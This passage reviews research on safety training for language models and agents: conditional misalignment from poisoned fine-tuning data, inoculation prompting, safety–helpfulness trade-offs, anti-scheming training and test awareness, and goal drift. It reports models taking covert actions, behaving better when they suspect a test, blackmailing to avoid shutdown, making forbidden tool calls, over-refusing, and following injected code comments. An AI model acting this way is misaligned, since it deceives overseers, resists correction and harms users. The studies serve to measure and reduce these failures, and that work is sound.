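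*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The penalty reduced misalignment but also prevented the model from learning tasks whose rules depart from the usual ones. A surrogate goal might run into the same problem, because the penalty would apply to the target behaviour itself. For example, raising the chance of giving in to a threat to burn money from 10% to 60% requires a KL divergence of about 0.55 nats on that prompt. The study got its best results by mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data, and adding about 5% was enough to work well.

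Training on harmless examples afterwards can also suppress misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 such examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. However, these results come from ordinary test questions, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct can survive in contexts that resemble the harmful training data.

In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original GPT-4o's, whereas the accuracy of the original insecure-code models on that benchmark had fallen to 47.4%. Such a change could therefore go entirely undetected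 in benchmark scores like those that Maiya and colleagues used to check their trained characters.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Ordinary conversations reduced misalignment more when GPT-4o was trained on them after the insecure code instead of alongside it. Training on 10,000 of them afterwards lowered the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%.

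Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from three kinds of training data while keeping the trained behaviour. This resembles the control with the security class, since the prompt makes the model less likely to learn malice as its default.

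The prompt can then trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated in this way gave such answers under other system prompts, including harmless ones such as "You are a truthful assistant." The control with the security class had a similar weakness in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate in GPT-4o was 0.3%.

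Training a model on its own answers also reduced misalignment here, but only partly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that requested them. When they later restored that prompt and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the wrong answers used in training came from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Under a prompt with the opposite instruction, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

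*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. With the best-documented version of this method, a model later fine-tuned on risky advice had a misalignment rate of 17% outside the field of that advice, compared with 41% without the inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside the field and better within it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses consistency training to try to close the gap that inoculation leaves, and tests each model both without a system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored.

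## Safety training of tool-using agents and its cost in helpfulness

An agent can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks for an increase in a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't name the dose. The agent has no reason to refuse, but it should check the patient's records or ask rather than guess. Safety training aims to make agents cautious when important information is missing, and the obvious side effect is that they stop too often.

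### How ToolEmu scores an agent

ToolEmu, the benchmark that contains the metformin request, has 144 such tasks, all with simulated tools. When the agent calls a tool, a second language model generates a plausible result. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. For the safety score, it also receives a list of the task's missing details and likely risks, which the agent never sees.

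The benchmark's original instructions for scoring helpfulness largely asked whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut removed every reference to safety from them, so that a reckless agent could still get full marks for helpfulness. Typical scores are then:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task recklessly | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 |
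| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

In the metformin task, Qwen 2.5 7B raised the dose to a guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Nobody answers the agent's question, as in the earlier test of agents that had to confirm before acting, so the helpfulness score somewhat understates how helpful asking would be in practice.

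### Safety first, then helpfulness

Plaut collected transcripts from 27 models on all 144 tasks and turned them into preference pairs for DPO. Each pair targeted either safety or helpfulness, and the preferred transcript scored at least two points higher on that measure than the rejected one. Plaut used these pairs to train LoRA adapters for four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with half the tasks used for training and half for testing. GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B served as scorers. An agent trained on one scorer's judgments was always tested with the other, so it could not do well merely by learning one scorer's quirks.

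Earlier studies of chat models had found that later training easily undoes safety training, and Plaut expected the same here. But the four models were already unsafe on these tasks, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards, and measured what remained with

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

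where $S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for the two in that order. A value of 1 means that the second stage took nothing away, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one trained only for helpfulness. For Phi 4, the three safety scores were 2.39, 1.55 and 2.66, which gives $(2.39-1.55)/(2.66-1.55) \approx 0.76$.

The average over the four models was 0.84. In the opposite order, almost none of the difference in helpfulness remained: the average was 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how strongly DPO penalised drift. The table below shows the published scores for the weaker penalty, averaged over the four models and both scorers.

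| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Training for helpfulness alone did not make the models more helpful on average. Three of them improved by about 0.1 and Llama got worse. After safety training, the helpfulness stage recovered only 0.14 of the 0.74 points that the models had lost. The 84% may therefore reflect weak helpfulness training more than durable safety training. Plaut mentions this possibility and doubts it, but has not ruled it out. The result is not good evidence against the forgetting described in the previous section until someone repeats the experiment with helpfulness training that clearly works.

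The cost of the safety training is clearer. It raised safety by about one point and lowered helpfulness by about three-quarters of a point.

### Why training for both found no better compromise

Plaut also compared each trained model with its own starting point and plotted the change in safety against the change in helpfulness. The points fell close to a downward line that accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). The models trained only for helpfulness changed little, so their distance from the other points might have produced this fit, but $R^2$ recalculated from the published scores without those models is still about 0.67.

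Training for both safety and helpfulness used pairs of transcripts in which the preferred one had the higher average of the two scores. The resulting models fell on the same trade-off line as the models trained for safety alone, losing about 0.7 points of helpfulness for each point of safety gained.

The tasks don't require this trade-off. GPT-5.1, without this training, scored 2.5 to 2.6 for helpfulness and 2.2 to 2.5 for safety, depending on the scorer. The training data included its transcripts, so the models had examples of behavior that was both safe and helpful.

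One likely cause is a shortage of pairs. The two joint datasets had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single goal. Plaut made three passes through the joint data instead of one, but acknowledges that repetition does not replace more data.

The rule for choosing the pairs may have mattered more than their number. The two transcripts in a pair had to have average scores at least two points apart. A perfect transcript averages 3. An outright refusal averages 1.5 (3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness), and so does a reckless completion (0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness). The joint data therefore cannot have contained a single pair that preferred careful completion to either of these, though the models needed to avoid both. A rejected transcript had to average 1 or less, so most rejected runs must have been unsafe attempts that also failed, which taught the models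 that botched attempts are bad.

A developer could fix this by keeping only pairs in which the preferred transcript is much better on one score and no worse on the other. Nobody has tested that on ToolEmu, and it might not be enough. Gathering information and then acting on it correctly takes more skill than stopping, and a model with 8 billion parameters may only be able to learn to stop. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, the data or a real conflict between safety and helpfulness. The selection rule and GPT-5.1's scores both suggest that the cause is the set-up rather than a general limit.

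Some newer methods avoid adding safety and helpfulness together into a single objective. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes two of them. AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful requests with worked examples of harmless multi-step tasks. FATE turns an agent's own failures into corrected examples and filters them separately for security, usefulness and excessive refusal. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 families of tasks and found none that reliably both did the authorised work and blocked hidden harm. A plug-in wrapper, which the paper calls a Thought aligner, may help. It raised completion of authorised work in all ten configurations tested, and maintained or improved blocking in eight.

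### Telling the agent to quit

Prompting seems to achieve the same safety with almost no loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, ran 12 models on ToolEmu with an instruction to quit whenever they could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Safety rose by 0.40 points on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

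The small loss in helpfulness is probably due to the scoring. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks, yet its helpfulness fell only from 1.05 to 1.03. Unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 for helpfulness in Bonagiri and colleagues' study and 2.25 in Plaut's, although Qwen 3 32B did the scoring both times. Bonagiri and colleagues seem to have used the original scoring instructions, under which a reckless completion already scores low, so an agent that quits instead loses little. Under Plaut's scoring, quitting would have lowered helpfulness much more.

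The instruction also had no useful effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which never quit. Its safety score went from 0.45 to 0.41. In Plaut's experiment, safety fine-tuning raised the same model's safety score from 1.2 to 2.5 but halved its helpfulness, from about 2.3 to 1.1. The instruction worked better on GPT-5, raising its safety from 1.78 to 2.11 and lowering its helpfulness from 1.96 to 1.91. GPT-5 quit only 12% of its tasks.

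### Training an agent not to act covertly

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train agents not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers used these actions as a measurable stand-in for scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aims.

The training method, deliberative alignment, starts from a written specification of how the model should behave. The model first works through example situations with the specification in its prompt, reasoning about which rules apply. The developer then trains the model to behave the same way without the specification in its prompt, as in the first stage of character training. In deliberative alignment, the model also learns to recall the rules and apply them in its chain of thought before it acts.

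*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini across 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite the work as evidence that changing how a model reasons can change what it does.

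The drop is hard to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that they became more common without it. A trained model could therefore score well partly because it recognises tests.

Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the trained model suspects a test, and let $c_a$ and $c_u$ be its rates of covert action with and without that suspicion. The measured rate is

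$$a\,c_a + (1-a)\,c_u = 0.4\%.$$

In the worst case, all the covert actions come from runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, and the rate in those runs is $c_u = 0.4\%/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of runs in which it does. If the model suspects a test in 80% of runs, $c_u$ is 2%, which is still a large improvement on 13%. If it suspects one in 97% of runs, $c_u$ is about 13%, and the training may have achieved nothing outside tests. Awareness could therefore explain the whole drop only if it were nearly universal, but the rate in runs without suspicion could easily be several times the measured 0.4%. Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough estimate of $a$, because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

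### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Much safety training and testing takes place in chat, where the model only writes text. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model is told that its weights will be replaced tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent would find the same news in one email among others about things like lunch plans and fire safety. It would have to notice that the email mattered, and nobody would tell it that it could copy itself.

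A chat answer arguably predicts an agent's conduct only if four differences between chat and agentic use don't matter: an agent receives longer and messier input, can take many more actions, gets feedback over many steps, and has a harness that shapes its planning and memory. Preference training has the same problem because it usually compares two short answers to a short prompt. Even a developer who trains a model inside a harness can't be sure that the behaviour will carry over to another company's harness.

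The evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite varies in strength, and they call it preliminary. The most relevant studies found that models usually refuse harmful requests in chat but often carry them out as agents, and that standard preference training fixed a misaligned model's behavior in chat but not in agent tasks. Other evidence is less direct. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate at an arithmetic game from about 7% to 74%, but we can infer little from this gain in ability about whether the model would behave worse.

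Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap directly by giving five open models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. The tests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and short programs checked each tool call for forbidden actions such as skipping a required approval. The last two columns below count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

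| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, neutral prompt | Unsafe call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but behaved very differently once they had tools, so the refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how they acted with tools. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model, though they barely helped Mistral. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the wording of the requests, since the versions with tools named the tool to use. Command R's figures were also low partly because it tended not to use tools, calling one for only 40% of harmless requests.

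Activation steering had the same trade-off as Plaut's training. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's hidden states that was associated with refusal and added it while the model had tools. On Qwen, the strongest setting that still gave coherent output reduced the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that led to tool use from 66% to 48%. On Mistral and Llama, removing nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90% of harmless ones. A weaker setting on Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. In general, steering affected whether a model used tools more than how safely it used them. Whenever a model still called tools on more than a tenth of the prompts, over half of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe.

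Larger commercial models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, mostly with jailbreak prompts. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 31%. An instruction to check that each action was authorised raised these figures to 95% and 73%. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools at all in 74% of cases, which accounts for much of its lead. When they did call a tool, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

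Cartagena and Teixeira also counted cases in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final text. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 79% of its refusals came with a forbidden call. This figure may overstate the harm, because in most of the test's domains any call to a tool that returns sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model then declined to pass the data on. Such a refusal still prevents some harm when the agent has only read data, but it comes too late if the forbidden call sent a file or changed a record.

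A wrapper that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the agent became safer because of the wrapper, not because of a change in the model's behavior. An action that the wrapper's rules don't cover would still go through.

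### Chat training that does change agents

Safety training in chat can carry over to agents if the examples teach the right thing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic dealt with misconduct in tests where an agent could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. They concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved largely because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

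The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the agent behaved well, but the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using a system prompt that also told the model, for example, to be open about its reasoning and respect established rules. They removed these extra instructions before training. In the new answers, the agent explained why it was declining to misbehave, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

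Training on about 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of agent situations. In the conversations, the model had no tools and advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

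The advice also helped more outside the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A low rate of misbehavior on a test that resembles the training data is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. This is one reason Apollo Research and OpenAI tested with unfamiliar situations.

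Anthropic also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises used in reinforcement learning. The tools were never needed and the users' requests stayed the same, yet conduct in the agent tests improved faster. Perhaps the model had partly learned to associate caution with a plain chat format, and the extra text weakened that association. Anthropic evaluated its own models with its own tests. These measured misconduct and knowledge of the constitution rather than performance on everyday tasks, so they don't show whether this training reduces helpfulness less than Plaut's did.

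## Keeping an agent to its goal over long tasks

A goal in the system prompt stays the same while the rest of the agent's input grows with every message, tool result and action. If the purchasing agent is told to buy recycled paper, it might start buying whatever is cheapest after thirty emails about tight budgets. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues call an agent's tendency to depart from its original instructions over time goal drift.

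### A fund manager under pressure

The agent manages a fictional investment fund and trades once per simulated quarter. Its system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. The stocks fall into two groups, each suited to one of the goals, so money spent on one goal can't be spent on the other.

In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 quarters while receiving messages that pushed it towards the other goal. These included news of competitors doing better, complaints from the fund's stakeholders, distracting technical questions and, once it had strayed, articles praising the new direction. None directly told it to change its goal. The messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that a change would benefit pension funds.

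In another experiment, called goal switching, the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice that the fund had grown large enough and switch back. The researchers measured its behavior over the next ten quarters.

They scored drift against a baseline run with no pressure and no history. If the agent puts a share $\phi_b$ of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ in the test run, then

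$$\text{drift through action} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. After a goal switch, a second score measures drift through inaction. It is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run.

Because the formula turns negative differences into zero before averaging, random variation alone produces a positive score. If the true difference is zero and the measured difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is about 0.04. This bias hardly affects the large scores below, but a score of a few hundredths is not evidence of drift.

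The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager would also consider what clients want.

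The stronger prompt did not solve goal switching. Drift increased as the history before the switch grew from an average of about 3,000 tokens after 2 quarters to 91,000 after 64. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction after the longest history with pressure added. It bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, so the paper's description of its adherence as "nearly perfect" fits its purchases much better than its holdings.

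### Why a long history causes drift

Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find out which part mattered. When they replaced it with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies and tool calls with random strings, agents that had seen more of these strings did worse. This suggests the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

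The most useful test for scaffolding cleared the agent's history after the first phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer rose with the length of that phase. This fits the reason Oesterheld and colleagues gave for using separate contexts. A harness could similarly start a new call from time to time, containing only the goal and the current state of the work. The agent would lose anything it had not written down, and the experiment did not test whether that loss would outweigh the benefit.

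### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, none of the models drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 quarters.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each model the history of the same 30-quarter run, in which GPT-4o mini had strayed, and had the model continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini carried on drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only the two GPT-5 models reliably recovered. Because the test used only one bad history, the results may not apply to others. A second simulation, in which agents ranked patients in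 an emergency room, suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task.

When the goal switched after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from an inherited history within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done. This matters for any harness that hands unfinished work from a cheap model to a better one, because the better model also receives the record of the cheap model's mistakes.

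Changing the instructions halfway through did not always change an agent's goal either. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to set the opposite goal, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

Training a model to rank its instructions, as in the instruction hierarchy described earlier, may not prevent drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, but it drifted easily. Gemini usually obeyed the user in these conflicts but resisted drift better than Qwen3 in several tests.

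Coding agents can drift within a few requests. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests and a standing rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. In one set-up, the rule was to save time by reusing a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed this rule in all ten runs at the start but had broken it in all ten by the ninth request. There was little drift when the rule instead required the check and the comments contained arguments for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule, but Grok exported personal data without anonymising it when comments described this as more useful.

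Some of this behavior may not count as failure. GPT-5 mini's violations made the code safer, and some comments in the study looked like orders from the company's legal department. But an attacker could write the same comments, so this is also a form of prompt injection. New comments appeared as the work went on, so the effect of a longer history is hard to separate from that of repeated argument.

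### A trained supervisor for an unmodified agent

A harness can also detect drift and correct it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) added a supervising model to an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The executor, which ran the searches, was Qwen 2.5 7B with its weights left unchanged, and the supervisor was the stronger Qwen3-8B. In a typical case of drift, the executor had already found the actress it needed but ran three more searches about the same film.

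Before each of the executor's actions, the supervisor reads the question and the history and makes a quick yes-or-no judgement of whether the next action is critical. The harness converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a priority $v$ between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the developer, the supervisor intervenes with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{v/(1-v)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}.$$

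With a threshold of 0.8, the supervisor intervenes half the time when the priority is 0.8 and 20% of the time when it is 0.5. To intervene, the supervisor reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, such as an exact search to run next. The executor sees the note for only one action. The quick judgement takes under 0.3 seconds, while a note takes about 30 seconds.

Shen and colleagues trained both parts of the supervisor with reinforcement learning. They took partly finished searches, generated four different notes for each and ran the executor twice after every note, as well as twice with no note. A note earned a positive training signal if it led to better answers than the average of all these alternatives. For the quick judgement, the target was

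$$q = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \big|\bar R_j - b\big|,$$

where $\bar R_j$ is the average score after note $j$ and $b$ is the average without a note. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, the supervisor learns where a note could change the result, for better or worse. It also responds to luck. If notes made no difference and the executor simply had an even chance of a fully right or fully wrong answer, $q$ would still average 0.375.

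The researchers compared this with two common kinds of scaffolding, using the same supervising model. In planning, the supervisor writes a plan before the executor starts. In verification, the supervisor checks the final answer and can send it back up to three times. Without a supervisor, the executor averaged 42.7 out of 100 over seven question-answering benchmarks and took 6.4 turns per question. The table shows changes in the average score.

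| Supervision | Change, untrained | Turns, untrained | Change, trained | Turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +1.0 | 8.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Verification | −1.1 | 7.8 | +2.2 | 6.8 |
| Steering during the task | +1.84 | 6.5 | +6.66 | 6.2 |

The trained supervisor achieved this with an average of 0.93 notes per question. Its gain is far larger than chance would explain, but the untrained results are too close together to rank. The 95% margin on a change in the average is roughly two points, given about 6,000 questions, independent runs and one benchmark with only 125 questions. These scores measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. When a language model judged the same answers by meaning, trained steering still gained the most, at 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 for untrained planning and 1.6 for untrained steering.

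In this experiment, fine-tuning changed only the wrapper, not the main model, as with the translator that Oesterheld and colleagues trained for surrogate threats. The developer can therefore replace the main model without repeating the training. The supervisor had trained only with Qwen, but it also raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B by 15.8 points, Mistral 7B by 12.0 and Phi 4 by 5.9. It helped on two of three harder benchmarks that required searching the live web, raising accuracy on Frames from 26% to 36%.

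This training doesn't change the executor's own abilities, because its weights stay the same and the developer can switch the supervisor off. But every benchmark involved searching for answers, so the results don't show how the supervisor would affect an agent writing code or doing mathematics. Part of the gain may also come from a stronger model choosing better searches, rather than from correcting drift. The paper doesn't compare the pair with Qwen3-8B doing the whole search itself.

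### Scaffolding that makes a strong model worse

The executors in that study were small models with plenty of room to improve. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how the benefit of scaffolding depends on the model using it. They asked strong models to write a harness for a weaker one, using any mixture of prompts, code and checks. The tasks were four sets of questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Five models each built three harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and three for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started out much better at these questions.

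| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

GPT-5.4-mini improved in all 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Gemini got worse in nine of its 20, mostly on the two benchmarks where it was already strong. Nearly all of Gemini's overall gain came from BigToM, whose questions are so regular that code can answer most of them without calling the model.

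Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the size of the gain and the room for improvement. This overstates the link, because both quantities depend on the starting score. If every harness produced the same final score, the correlation would be perfect regardless of how the harnesses worked. The nine losses are better evidence that extra prompts and rules can spoil answers a model would have got right. The builders would also have had trouble noticing a two-point loss on MuMA-ToM, because they could practise on only about 45 questions, and two points is less than one question.

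These were single questions rather than long tasks, but the earlier results for AgentSys on GPT-5.1 and for code guards on the strongest airline agent suggest the same thing. However, scaffolding doesn't always hurt strong models. Rodionov found that GPT-5.6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, still did better with a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 than with a general one, although the specialized harness supplied no new rules or solutions. Qian and colleagues recommend adding scaffolding only to the parts of a task where measurements show the model needs it.

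### Optional advice and required steps

An agent can also lose sight of its goal by settling for easy work. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. The agent had ten attempts per session. After each one, the harness trained a small image-and-text model on the chosen examples and reported the model's test score.

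Without guidance, the agent found a workable approach early and then mostly adjusted the proportions of data from different sources. The researchers tried four kinds of guidance. Two were optional: a list of possible strategies and summaries of research papers. The third required the agent to cite concrete evidence and state a hypothesis before each change, and the fourth required it to choose, adapt and implement a published method every time. A language model then labelled each attempt.

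| Guidance | Average best score | Attempts using a new kind of method | Attempts based on evidence | Shallow attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Optional research papers | 33.6 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Required evidence | 32.9 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Required adaptation of a paper | 34.0 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

With optional guidance, the agent wrote about more sophisticated methods but still tended to implement the easiest version, such as a new quota or a length limit. Requiring it to adapt a paper did change what it implemented. In the best session, it selected the examples that were hardest for the model, then filtered out the very hardest as probable errors. That session scored 34.9, compared with a best of 34.0 without guidance.

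The comparison has only three sessions per condition, and the averages of 33.7 and 34.0 are too close to tell apart. The evidence label also partly repeats the instruction, since an agent that must cite a method will nearly always appear to have a reason. The rise in new kinds of method from 27% to 67% is more convincing. An agent can follow a procedure faithfully and still do poorly at the task. When required to give evidence, the agent followed the procedure in most attempts but got the lowest average score.

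The paper calls all four kinds of guidance "scaffolds", but the differences it describes are in the wording of the prompt. Requiring steps in the prompt can therefore change what an agent does, even if no code enforces them. Code would still be safer in a task long enough for the agent to drift from the procedure.

### How often the wrapper acts

A wrapper that leaves most inputs alone, like the surrogate-goal scaffold, can do damage only through its false positives. A supervisor that writes a note on most tasks can help or harm performance on any of them, depending on whether the notes are good. Even at 0.93 notes per question, only about 39% of questions would receive none if the notes were distributed at random. Each note disappears after one action, but the search it prompted stays in the history.

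Shen and colleagues varied the frequency of supervision in a team of five agents: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a writer. The supervisor could add advice to work passed between agents or send the work back. Without a supervisor, the team scored 42.5 and took 9.2 turns per question.

| Supervisor | Interventions per question | Turns | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 3.4 | 13.5 | −1.0 |
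| Untrained, at every handover | 10.2 | 24.1 | −7.1 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 2.7 | 10.4 | +3.9 |
| Trained, at every handover | 6.0 | 11.9 | +5.3 |

The untrained supervisor did much more harm when it acted more often, while the trained one became more useful. With a single executor, the trained supervisor raised the score by 17.1 points when it steered at the highest frequency. A supervisor that acts this often does much of the reasoning, so its competence matters as much as the executor's.

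Training may not have removed the harm entirely. The team's scores fell by 2 to 4 points at both frequencies on Natural Questions and PopQA, two benchmarks of questions that need only one lookup, while its score on one multi-step benchmark rose by up to 18 points. Either fall could be chance, but the pattern resembles Gemini's losses on questions it could already answer. The developer can change the threshold without retraining, so it makes sense to test each setting both on tasks where the agent drifts and on tasks it already does well.
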